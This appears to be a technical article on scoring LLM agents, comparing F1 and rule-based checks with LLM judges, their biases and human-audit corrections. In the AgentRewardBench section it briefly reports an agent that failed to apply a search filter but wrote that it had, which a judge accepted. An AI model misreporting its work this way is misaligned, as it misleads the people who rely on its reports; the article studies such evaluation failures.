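Without a reference, the judges did no better on Llama 3.3 70B's plans than a judge that passed everything, and only slightly better on Qwen3-32B's. One reason is the prompt, which told them to give full marks unless they saw a clear violation. Verma and colleagues tried having the judges start from half marks instead. Average alignment on the hard requests rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' plans, but by at most 1 point for the others. They conclude that request difficulty is the main limit for capable models. Leniency and difficulty are hard to separate here, because a judge that cannot find the errors in a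 plan will also give it full marks.

The program is an imperfect standard. One person checked 120 plans on hard requests and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, but with only 82.5% of those for argument names, mostly because the program penalized extra arguments that the tool allows. The checker could see the program's scores, which may have raised the agreement. Verma and colleagues then replaced the disputed scores with the checker's. By their published figures, this moved QwQ-32B from first to third among the judges and put GPT-OSS-120B first.

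The program also ignores the values of the arguments, and the judges were instructed to ignore them too. A plan to refund $5,000 instead of $50 could get full marks from both. The results therefore cover the structure of a plan but not whether carrying it out would have the correct outcome.

### Anchoring on the reference answer

A reference answer helps a judge find errors, but the judge may reject a valid answer that differs from the reference or accept a wrong one that resembles it. F1 can misscore these answers in the same way. If the reference is wrong, F1 and a judge that follows the reference will agree on the wrong score.

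In *AgentJudgeBench*, giving judges the correct calls raised alignment for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Gemini's loss came from judging the order of the calls, where its alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. To test this, they had Gemini and QwQ-32B judge plans by Llama 3.3 70B against a wrong reference, taken from a different record with the same pattern of steps.

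| Judge and difficulty | No reference | Right reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 92.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B, easy | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B, medium | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hard | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

QwQ-32B scored the plans about as well with a wrong reference as with none, so it seems to have ignored a reference that made no sense. Gemini's alignment was lower with a reference than without one, and almost the same whether the reference was right or wrong. Verma and colleagues take this as proof that Gemini anchors on any reference it is given.

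That reading is doubtful. If Gemini had compared each plan with calls from an unrelated task, it should have failed most of the plans, and its alignment should have fallen sharply. More likely, the presence of a reference, or the wording around it, changed how Gemini graded. The prompt with the reference also differs in other ways, such as an instruction to treat the rule-based scorer as correct. Running that prompt without the reference would help separate the two causes. In the main results, Gemini's figure for the hard requests with the right reference is 82.2% instead of 78.9%, so the match may also be less exact than it looks.

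The direction of the effect is also unclear, and it may run both ways. According to the main text, Gemini penalizes valid plans that are in a different order, but in the detailed examples it gives incomplete plans too much credit.

Evaluators can run a simpler version of this test by giving the judge 50 correct answers, each with a plausible but wrong reference. If the judge fails the answers, it follows the reference closely, and any mistake in the company's answer key will carry into the scores. If it passes them, it relies on its training, which may not cover the company's rules. A second set of correct answers that differ from a correct reference in wording or order shows whether the judge rejects valid alternatives. If it does, evaluators can specify which differences matter, for example that order counts only when one step needs the result of another. They should also review the tasks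 on which the verdict changes when they remove the reference.

### Prompts, settings and model versions

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the judge's settings. Verma and colleagues found that a rubric with a definition for each point raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a short free-form instruction when Qwen3-32B judged Llama 3.3 70B's plans. When QwQ-32B judged plans from SmolLM3, the weakest model, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The rubric included an instruction to prefer full marks, which helps most when the plans are good, and this may explain why the gain disappeared on SmolLM3's plans for hard requests.

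Turning reasoning on or off in QwQ-32B made almost no difference, changing alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Temperature changed it by at most 0.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for another. But these are averages over thousands of plans, so individual verdicts could have changed in both directions and cancelled out. The reasoning result may also not carry over to tasks where the judge has to check figures or work out an answer.

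A new version of a judge can behave differently even if it scores about the same on an easy test. In Norman and colleagues' results, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had nearly identical kappas with human preferences on MT-Bench, from 0.451 to 0.457. On JudgeBench their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Providers can also change a hosted model without announcing it. A company that tests one vendor's agent in March and another's in September may therefore be scoring them with different judges.

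To detect changes in the judge, evaluators can save a sample of about a hundred answers with the judge's verdicts and regrade it before each new evaluation. If the verdicts have shifted, the evaluators need to regrade all the agents' saved answers with the current judge. They can also grade the sample with a few rewordings of the prompt to see how much the wording affects the verdicts.

### Panels of judges

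A panel combines the scores of several judges, usually by averaging them or taking a majority vote. If three judges each get 20% of verdicts wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same answers, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

Panels work best against biases that differ between judges. Self-preference is the clearest case, because an agent's own model has only one vote. Averaging five judges would reduce a 4.6-point bonus from one of them to about 0.9 points. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as each member. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. A panel can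 also introduce bias when comparing two vendors' models if it includes a judge from the same family as one model but none from the other's family.

Judges' preferences for an answer's position may partly cancel out in a panel, but swapping the order of the answers is cheaper and more reliable. Averaging the panel's scores produces a middle level of strictness, which is not necessarily the correct one.

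A panel keeps any bias that its members share. Most of the judges in the padding test favored longer answers, so a vote among them would too. Both of Flynt's judges missed the same unopened page because neither had the search log. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a panel of all six general judges reached 79.5% on the hard requests without a reference, compared with 79.8% for the best single judge. The six judges shared a prompt with an instruction to prefer full marks, and they tended to fail on the same plans. Adding more judges would not have helped much, but testing even one judge on planted errors could have exposed the problem.

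## Why the two scores rank agents differently on workplace tasks

A judge that scores every agent five points too high still ranks the agents correctly. The order changes only when the judge's error differs from one agent to another. Suppose agent A is truly better than agent B, and count a scorer's error as its score minus the true success rate. The scorer puts B first exactly when

B's error − A's error > A's true success rate − B's true success rate

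*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives this condition for judge scores corrected with fixed error rates, but the arithmetic is the same for F1.

In an invented example, a terse agent and a wordy agent each answer 100 questions, and F1 has a pass mark.

| | Terse agent | Wordy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 80 |
| Right answers that F1 passes | 65 | 50 |
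| Wrong answers that F1 passes | 3 | 2 |
| F1 pass rate (error) | 68% (−2) | 52% (−28) |
| Right answers that the judge passes | 68 | 78 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 4 | 8 |
| Judge pass rate (error) | 72% (+2) | 86% (+6) |

F1 marks many of the wordy agent's correct answers wrong because they contain extra words. Its errors for the two agents differ by 26 points, which is more than the wordy agent's true lead of 10 points, so F1 ranks the terse agent first. The judge scores both agents too high, but its errors differ by only 4 points, so it ranks them correctly.

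Now suppose the wordy agent had given only 68 right answers and the scorers' errors stayed the same. F1 would correctly rank the terse agent first, at 68% to 40%, but the judge would put it second, at 72% to 74%. The terse agent leads on F1 and the wordy agent leads with the judge in both cases, so you can't tell from the two scores alone which scorer has the order wrong.

When the true gap between two agents is small, a slight difference in the judge's error rates for them can reverse their ranking. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a new product version that is 2 points better than the old one. A judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones for both versions would shrink the lead to 1.7 points. If the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, the new version appears to be 0.25 points worse.

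A judge can treat two agents differently even when it isn't told which is which, because the agents work in different ways. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that graded web agents. The judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% of those among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs may also involve harder tasks, but an agent that takes more steps could still have more of its successful runs rejected.

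A judge can also score the better agent too low. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models graded other models' multiple-choice answers, using their own answers as the key. The judges understated the accuracy of models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that got a question wrong would mark the right answer as wrong.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

F1 and an LLM judge can also rank agents in opposite orders when neither is wrong, because the two scores measure different qualities.

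Suppose two agents each fill in ten records of ten fields. The first gets nine fields right in every record. The second gets every field right in seven records and every field wrong in the other three. The first agent has the higher average item F1, 0.90 to 0.70, but none of its records are fully correct, compared with 70% of the second agent's. A clerk who checks every record anyway might prefer the first agent, while a company that uses the records without checking them would probably prefer the second.

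The closest real case is Apple's *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It tested agents on 258 tasks in simulated phone and consumer apps, such as email, shopping and to-do lists. The agents had to read details from pictures and use them to create or change records. The apps are not enterprise systems, but many office tasks also end in changed records.

Their F1 is a version of item F1 that gives credit for partial matches. A program matches the records the agent created, changed or deleted with the expected ones, then scores each match by averaging the scores of its fields. IDs and numbers must match exactly, while free text earns partial credit for similar wording. The program calculates precision and recall from these matches, but sets F1 to 0 if the agent changed a table it should have left alone.

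An LLM judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also graded every run. It checked whether the agent completed the main action, followed every instruction, used its tools validly, avoided side effects and gave accurate information. A run succeeded only if it met all five criteria.

| Model | F1 over final records | Runs that met all five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.865 | 41.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.848 | 48.8% |
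| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.619 | 36.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.641 | 11.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus on F1 but trails it by 7.3 points on success. Across all 14 model configurations, the two scores rank 16 of the 91 pairs in opposite orders.

Of the runs that closely matched the expected records (an F1 of at least 0.8), 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Opus's failed the rubric. According to Ma and colleagues, the agents had usually completed the main action but had missed an instruction, given a wrong fact or made an extra change. For example, an agent that creates four calendar events with five fields each but gets one date wrong would have an F1 of about 0.95. An agent that creates all four correctly but adds a fifth would have an F1 of 0.89. Both would fail the rubric.

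Among these high-F1 runs, GPT-5.4 had more accuracy failures than Opus (72 to 66) and more side-effect failures (32 to 22). Ma and colleagues attribute the reversal to these errors, but the errors probably explain only part of it. If both agents had the same number of high-F1 runs, the difference between 52% and 48% could account for at most about 4 of the 7.3 points. The rest would have to come from Opus having more high-F1 runs, despite its lower average, or from Opus runs that passed the rubric with an F1 below 0.8. Runs of the second kind are worth checking, because either the expected records left out a valid solution or the judge missed an error.

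### Checking the judge and the size of the gap

Opus also leads GPT-5.4 by 7.1 points when Gemini 3.0 Flash is the judge and by 11.3 points when a large Qwen model is. This suggests that its lead under Sonnet is not only due to Sonnet favoring a model from its own family. Sonnet also had the evidence it needed in the images, the tool results and the database changes, and its prompt instructed it not to trust the agent's own claims.

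Three experts labelled 100 of the runs, and Sonnet agreed with the majority on 86. Sonnet was stricter, passing 34 runs to the experts' 44. Ma and colleagues do not report these errors by agent, so Sonnet may have been stricter with GPT-5.4 than with Opus.

Chance is harder to rule out. Treating the two agents' results as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 16 points for Opus's lead on success. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow that interval. GPT-5.4 leads on F1 by only 0.017, so the two agents may be practically tied on F1, with Opus probably ahead on success.

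Gemini 3.0 Flash ranks last of the 14 configurations on F1, behind the small Qwen 3.5 4B, but fifth on success, 25 points ahead of Qwen. It appears in nine of the 16 pairs that the two scores rank in opposite order.

The rule that sets F1 to 0 could be why Flash falls behind on F1. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning has nearly the same success rate as Flash, at 36.1%, but an F1 of 0.811. If Flash's records were otherwise as good, zeros on about a quarter of its runs would explain the difference in F1. The judge may have failed those runs too. If so, the runs would do badly on both scores, and Flash would fall behind on F1 because other agents' failed runs still earned partial F1 credit.

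Evaluators can check how much of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from partial credit by counting the runs in which every record is correct. If this count ranks the agents in the same order as the judge, the disagreement comes from the all-or-nothing rule rather than the use of a language model.

### Rules that check the steps but not the result

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Dialpad, reports a clear reversal in rankings on workplace tasks, although its rule-based score is not F1. The study tested 17 models on 500 simulated support conversations based on workflows from real calls. A program checked whether the agent called every required tool, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool and ended the conversation. Five judges graded the same conversations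 on whether the agent completed the task, followed the workflow, obeyed the company's rules and was truthful about what it had done.

| Model | Passed the rules | Passed by the judges, average | Lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 6.6–17.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 14.6–31.2% |

Ministral scores 7 points higher than Qwen under rule-based scoring, but Qwen scores 7.6 to 14.2 points higher under the LLM judges, depending on the judge. With 500 conversations, neither lead is likely to be due to chance. One of the five judges is a Qwen model, but the other four also rank Qwen above Ministral.

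A conversation that failed the rules could not pass with a judge, and this link between the two scores should have made their rankings more similar. The rankings still differ because an agent can call the right tools and end the conversation without solving the problem. For example, an agent that looks up an order, misreads the delivery date and says goodbye would satisfy all three rules.

Laskar and colleagues have no human labels, so they cannot rule out that the judges scored Ministral too low. But even a perfect judge's scores could differ from the scores these rules produce, because the rules do not test whether the customer got the right help.

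### PolyWorkBench

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based score with a judge's score on longer office tasks. The benchmark has 67 tasks in commerce, law, manufacturing, localisation and knowledge work, with source material in several languages. Thirty agent systems produced 2,010 outputs.

The rule-based score, called Grade, uses weighted checks rather than F1. A task has about six checks on average, such as whether a spreadsheet contains all ten order rows, and an output earns the weight of each check it passes. Extra material lowers the Grade only if a check covers it, whereas it would always lower the precision part of F1. The LLM judge receives the finished output but not the agent's steps, and averages four marks, including language accuracy and task completion.

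The Grade and the judge's score have a correlation of only 0.23. Among the 82% of outputs with a Grade of at least 0.5, the correlation is about 0.02. In 415 cases, the Grade was 0.8 or more and the judge's score was 0.4 or less, while the reverse occurred 93 times. Li and colleagues conclude that the judge detects problems that the checks miss, mainly in long documents such as contract analyses and patent briefs.

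That conclusion depends on what a judge score of 0 means. About 667 of the judge scores (33.2%) are exactly 0, and the main text treats them as outright rejections. But an appendix table counts only non-zero scores in the judge's coverage of each system's outputs, which suggests that some zeros mark missing scores.

The averages in that table leave out the zeros. Qwen3.6 27B with the Claude Code agent software has 50 non-zero scores out of 67 and an average of 0.806. If the average included the 17 zeros, it would be at most 50 ÷ 67 = 0.746.

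The zeros are also unevenly spread across systems. The 18 systems in the table have 101 zeros among 1,206 outputs, or 8%. If both counts come from the same runs, the other 12 systems must have about 566 zeros among 804 outputs, or 70%.

A failed or unfinished judging run is a simpler explanation for so many zeros than poor work. GLM-5.1 has two to four zeros with each of three kinds of agent software. With a fourth, Hermes, its Grade is about the same, but this pairing is missing from the table, which is meant to include systems with non-zero scores on most tasks. A judge that accepted nearly all of GLM-5.1's work in three settings is unlikely to reject more than half of it in the fourth.

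There are 415 outputs with a high Grade and a low judge score, but only 93 with the reverse. This imbalance could disappear if the judge's zeros stand for missing scores. Only 4.7% of the judge's scores, or about 95 outputs, are above 0 but no higher than 0.5, so at least about 320 of the 415 low scores must be zeros. Without the zeros, at most about 95 outputs would have a high Grade and a low judge score, which is close to 93.

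The low judge scores for perfect outputs have a similar explanation. The 298 outputs with a Grade of 1 have an average judge score of 0.59. If a quarter of those scores were missing and counted as zero, the rest would average 0.79, a typical figure in the appendix table.

The effect on the correlation is harder to predict. Recording missing scores as zeros adds noise, which usually pulls a correlation towards 0. But about three-quarters of the non-zero scores are 0.8 or higher, and such a narrow range also keeps a correlation low. Settling this would require the judge's logs and the individual scores.

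The judge's identity is also unclear, because the main text names GPT-5.4 and the appendix names Claude Opus 4.7, which also powers some of the agents. In the appendix table, the seven Claude systems have a slightly lower average Grade than the other eleven (0.785 versus 0.791) but a higher average judge score (0.820 versus 0.787). Self-preference could explain this if Opus was the judge, but not if GPT-5.4 was. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 as the judge on a sample of 100. The ranking stayed nearly the same, but the scores changed by an average of 0.03, which is about as large as the Claude systems' advantage in judge score.

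Grade and the judge rank 54 of the 153 pairs of systems in that table in opposite orders. In 32 of the 54, both systems belong to a group of eleven whose Grades are within 0.02 of one another, so many of these reversals could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenClaw stands out because it comes sixteenth on Grade but ties for second on the judge's scores. It has non-zero scores on 65 of its 67 outputs, so missing scores cannot explain the difference.

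### Judges that cannot run the work

An LLM judge that cannot run an agent's code may overstate the agent's success. In *DataClawEval*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges grade one agent's work on 100 data-engineering tasks, using the same criteria as the benchmark's grading programs. The programs ran the work against live databases and gave it 74.3 out of 100. The judges saw only text and gave it 82.1 and 84.4.

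The judges overstate scores by more than the 6.8-point gap between the first and twelfth of the 16 agents on the benchmark. This would change the ranking only if the overstatement differed between agents, which Meng and colleagues could not test because they had the judges grade only one agent. The overstatement did vary with the database software. On tasks for Hive, a data-warehouse system, the agent scored 65.0 when graded by the programs and 81.3 and 82.4 when graded by the judges. A judge could therefore favour an agent whose mistakes are mostly on Hive tasks.

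### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Evaluators can start by grouping the disagreements by agent system and by which score is higher, then reading a few from each group. They should check the judge's fail verdicts as carefully as its pass verdicts. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday agent tasks, human annotators confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 pass verdicts on individual criteria but only 64 of its 80 fail verdicts.

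For each disagreement, evaluators need to decide whether either score is wrong by its own standard. F1 is wrong if it is meant to measure correctness and fails a correct answer because of its wording. But if item F1 gives 0.95 to a run with one wrong date and an all-or-nothing judge fails that run, both scores are right, and improving either scorer will not make them agree.

| Type of disagreement | Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to inspect |
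|---|---|---|---|
| One score is wrong | Token F1 is low and the judge passes, mostly for one agent | That agent writes longer answers or paraphrases | F1 after extracting the short answer |
| One score is wrong | Token F1 is high and the judge fails | The answer has a wrong number or an added "not", or the judge made a mistake | The decisive word or number, checked against the source record |
| One score is wrong | The judge passes and a check of the records fails | The judge did not see the records, or the check rejects a valid solution | What the judge received, then the expected records |
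| One score is wrong | The judge fails many successful long runs | The judge misses evidence in long transcripts | The judge's verdicts, grouped by length of run |
| One score is wrong | Many judge scores are exactly 0, mostly for a few agents | The judging run failed, or the program could not read the verdict | The judge's raw output |
| One score is wrong | An agent leads only when the judge comes from its own model family | Self-preference | Scores from a judge in an unrelated family |
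| Different qualities | Item F1 is high and an all-or-nothing rubric fails | One or two details are wrong | The share of tasks with every item correct |
| Different qualities | The final records are right and the judge fails | The agent misinformed the user or broke a rule along the way | The criterion that the judge failed |
| Different qualities | Most runs pass the rules and few pass with the judge | The rules check the agent's steps, not the result | What an agent could get wrong and still pass the rules |
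| Different qualities | The overall order differs, but the order within each task type does not | The two scores give different-sized leads on some task types | Results for each task type |

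## Using human labels to decide which score is wrong

Reading a few disagreements can reveal their causes, but not how often F1 or the judge is wrong. To measure that, evaluators need people to label a planned sample of answers as right or wrong. Several research teams have compared automatic scores with human labels, mostly on tasks outside the workplace. Their results suggest which score is more likely to be wrong, and a company can test that by auditing its own agents.

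### Rules and judges on web tasks

For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by four web-browsing agents. Some tasks came from WorkArena and WorkArena++, two tests set in ServiceNow, a platform for IT, human resources and customer service work. The rest involved shopping sites, forums, maps and the open web. Each test has official deterministic rules, such as comparing the reply with a fixed string or checking the final page, but these rules don't compute F1.

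The table compares the rules and a GPT-4o judge with the experts on 1,106 of the runs. Lù and colleagues published the first two rows, and the others are calculated from their figures.

| | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of passed runs that the experts also passed) | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| Specificity | 96% | 87% |
| Successful runs that the scorer failed | 130 | 50 |
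| Failed runs that the scorer passed | 32 | 106 |

The rules scored 162 runs wrongly and the judge 156, so neither was clearly more accurate overall. But when the rules were wrong they usually underrated the agent, while the judge usually overrated it. The experts put the overall success rate at 27%, the rules at 18% and the judge at 32%.

Rule-based scoring, like exact match, sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because the agent wrote it as a full sentence. The judge sometimes accepted an agent's own account of its work. In one WorkArena++ task, the judge passed a run in which the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, never succeeded, and wrote that it had.

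The rules worked well on the simple office tasks in WorkArena, where they passed 34 of the 37 successful runs (91.9%) and none of the failed ones. On WorkArena++, where a task combines several steps, they passed only 20 of 52 successful runs (38.5%), probably because longer tasks have more valid solutions than the rule writers foresaw. The share of successful runs that the judge passed also fell, from 94.6% to 55.8%, so replacing the rules with this judge would not have solved the problem.

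The order of the agents also depended on the scorer:

| Model | Success by experts | Success by judge | Success by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (no image tasks) | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The judge ranked the agents in the same order as the experts, but the rule-based scores put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. GPT-4o led Qwen by 9.0 points in the experts' labels and by only 3.6 in the judge's. Self-preference cannot explain the smaller lead, because the judge was GPT-4o and overstated Qwen's success the most.

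On the WebArena tasks alone, the experts again put GPT-4o 9 points ahead of Qwen, but both the rules and the judge ranked Qwen first. Evaluators who compared only the two automatic scores would have had no reason to doubt that ranking.

### F1 on short answers

Human checks of F1 itself come mainly from question answering. *REMEM* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) reports a human check of 100 answers from LoCoMo, a test of conversational memory. The human checkers accepted 71 answers and an LLM judge accepted 74, but the average F1 was only 0.41. The judge's scores also correlated more strongly with the human labels (0.83) than F1 did (0.55).

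A graded score can't match yes/no labels perfectly, so the comparison of correlations is slightly unfair to F1. Even so, 0.41 is 30 points too low as a success rate. The judge made seven errors. It accepted five wrong answers, which had incomplete lists or mistakes about time, and rejected two valid paraphrases. Its sensitivity was 97% (69 of 71) and its specificity 83% (24 of 29).

Ho, Huang and colleagues found in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) that F1 did worse on reading comprehension. They labelled 1,288 answers from eight models. With a pass mark of 0.50, F1's correlation with the labels was 0.40, and other pass marks gave 0.24 to 0.45. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.85 for the best judge.

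The labelled sample may have made F1 and exact match look worse than they usually are. On the full question sets, Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched the reference exactly 61% of the time on one dataset and 34% on another. But none of its 161 answers in the sample were exact matches, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. The sample probably contained too many questions on which exact match fails.

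The judge's reliability varied with the type of answer. Its correlation with human labels was 0.90 for numbers but 0.35 for job titles. When one model was asked which profession two men shared, it listed five jobs, but the reference answer was "actor". The judge passed the answer and the human labeller failed it. A company would have the same problem if an agent named five possible account managers when only one was right.

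Word overlap can still rank systems well when most answers are names. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked models about people, places and events in Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. They tested chrF rather than token F1. The two scores are similar, but chrF counts shared character sequences instead of words. On text questions, chrF's ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, against 0.95 for an LLM judge. On individual answers, the correlations were 0.59 for chrF and 0.79 for the judge.

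Ranking the models was fairly easy because there were only a handful and the best often led by 15 to 20 points. On questions about photographs, chrF's system-level correlation fell to 0.55, while the judge's was 1.00.

*Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks* (Zhang, Arvin and colleagues, 2026) is a rare comparison of automatic evaluators on workplace agents. It tested three evaluators at Amazon on agents that analysed supply-chain data. Experts found at least one fault in 33 of 72 cases. A judge that saw the agent's full record of actions passed 35 of the 39 sound cases and caught 30 of the 33 faulty ones. A judge that saw mainly text caught 29 of the faulty cases but passed only 20 of the sound ones. String checks, including word overlap and edit distance, rejected all 72 cases.

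On this evidence, F1 is most trustworthy for ranking agents that give short factual answers in the same format. If an agent writes sentences, F1 is a poor estimate of how often it is right. A judge usually gives a better estimate, provided it has the correct answer or the agent's tool outputs, but the results it marks as correct need checking on lists and long tasks. A company can't determine from these studies how often either score is wrong about its own agents.

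### Auditing both scores

The 200 invented answers used earlier to calculate kappa can show how an audit works. F1 passed 50% of them and the judge passed 70%. The evaluators divide the answers into four groups by the two verdicts, then label a random sample of 30 from each of the three larger groups and all ten from the smallest.

| Verdicts | Answers | Labelled | Right among those labelled | Estimated right in the group |
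|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 30 | 29 | 87 |
| Only the judge passes | 50 | 30 | 21 | 35 |
| Only F1 passes | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Both fail | 50 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 59 | 133 |

To get the last column, the evaluators multiply the share of right answers in each sample by the size of its group. For "both pass", this is 29 ÷ 30 × 90 = 87. The total is 133 right answers out of 200, or 66.5%. The judge's 70% is close to this, and F1's 50% is much too low. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 59%, because the sample contains too few of the answers that both scores passed.

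The same figures give the error rates of each score:

| | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed (sensitivity) | 93 of 133 (70%) | 122 of 133 (92%) |
| Wrong answers failed (specificity) | 60 of 67 (90%) | 49 of 67 (73%) |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 47 | 29 |

The judge's overall score is more accurate than its individual verdicts because its 18 wrong passes and 11 wrong fails partly cancel out. A manager who needs a success rate could use the judge here. Someone who wants to send only correct answers to customers might prefer F1, which passed seven wrong answers.

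A wrong reference answer can make both F1 and the judge score an answer incorrectly, and evaluators who label only the answers on which the scores disagree will miss such errors. In this example, assuming that the scores are right whenever they agree would give almost the same result, 65.5%.

The 95% interval for these 200 answers runs from about 62% to 71%. A simple random sample would need about 146 labels to be as precise as these 100. The interval for similar future tasks is wider, about 59% to 74%, because the 200 tasks are a sample.

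The labellers should not know which agent wrote an answer or what scores it received. A labeller who sees that the judge passed an answer may look less carefully for mistakes. The evaluators should remove the agents' names, shuffle the answers, and hide both scores and the judge's explanation. The labellers also need the company's records so they can check the facts and mark any reference answers that are wrong.

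Everyone involved in the audit has to agree on what counts as a correct answer before labelling starts. Libovický and colleagues had people label correctness, truthfulness, relevance and coherence separately. When Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about Czechia in Czech, 58.7% of its answers were correct, but only 53.4% met all four criteria. If the labellers apply more criteria than the judge does, the audit will count the resulting disagreements as judge errors.

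To check a ranking, evaluators have to audit each agent system separately, not just one, as in Fujitsu's EnterpriseBench.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Labelling half of the answers by hand removes much of the benefit of automatic scoring. When there are thousands of answers, evaluators can label a small share, estimate the judge's error rates from those labels, and use the error rates to correct its score on the rest. Rogan and Gladen published the usual formula for this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

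A judge passes most right answers and, by mistake, some wrong ones:

pass rate = true success rate × sensitivity + (1 − true success rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true success rate gives

corrected rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 62% of agent A's answers and 60% of agent B's. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.70 for A and 0.85 for B, perhaps because A's wrong answers sound more plausible.

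| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Calculation | (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 | (0.60 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.75 |
| Corrected rate | 53% | 60% |

The correction turns A's 2-point lead into a lead of nearly 7 points for B. If the evaluators had used the average specificity of 0.775 for both agents, the corrected rates would have been 59% for A and 56% for B, widening A's original lead. Using the same error rates for all agents requires fewer human labels, but the correction then cannot remove a bias towards one of them.

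In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem with real judges. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions rather than workplace tasks. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
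| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the judge ranked it well behind, and the correction with shared error rates made the result much worse. Separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity for Gemma added up to only 1.09, where 1 would mean that it passed right and wrong answers equally often.

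The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When this divisor is close to 0, a small error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity causes a large error in the corrected score. Fiedler recommends estimating the divisor for each model, with an interval, before trusting any correction. Similar values for two models are some evidence that they can safely share a correction, but not proof. In maths, the values for Gemma and Qwen did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction produced a false difference between the two models.

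Researchers also apply a judge's error rates to material on which they haven't measured them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two comments about a scientific paper made the same point, and corrected the model's results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, so the study had to assume the model's error rates were the same for those pairs. The paper describes this assumption as plausible but untested. A company makes a similar assumption when it measures a judge's error rates on last year's agent and uses them to correct this year's scores.

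### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's score without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The evaluators label a random sample of one agent's answers, measure how far the judge's pass rate in that sample is from the human one, and apply the difference to the remaining answers:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) in the labelled sample

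Suppose people accept 66 of 100 randomly chosen answers and the judge accepts 72 of the same 100. The judge also accepts 70% of another 1,000 answers. The estimated share that people would accept is 70% + (66% − 72%) = 64%.

If the judge and the human labellers disagree on 14 of the 100 labelled answers, the 95% interval is about ±7.8 points, compared with ±9.3 using the human labels alone. Using the judge's 1,100 verdicts therefore narrows the interval about as much as 43 more human labels would, a modest gain for that many verdicts.

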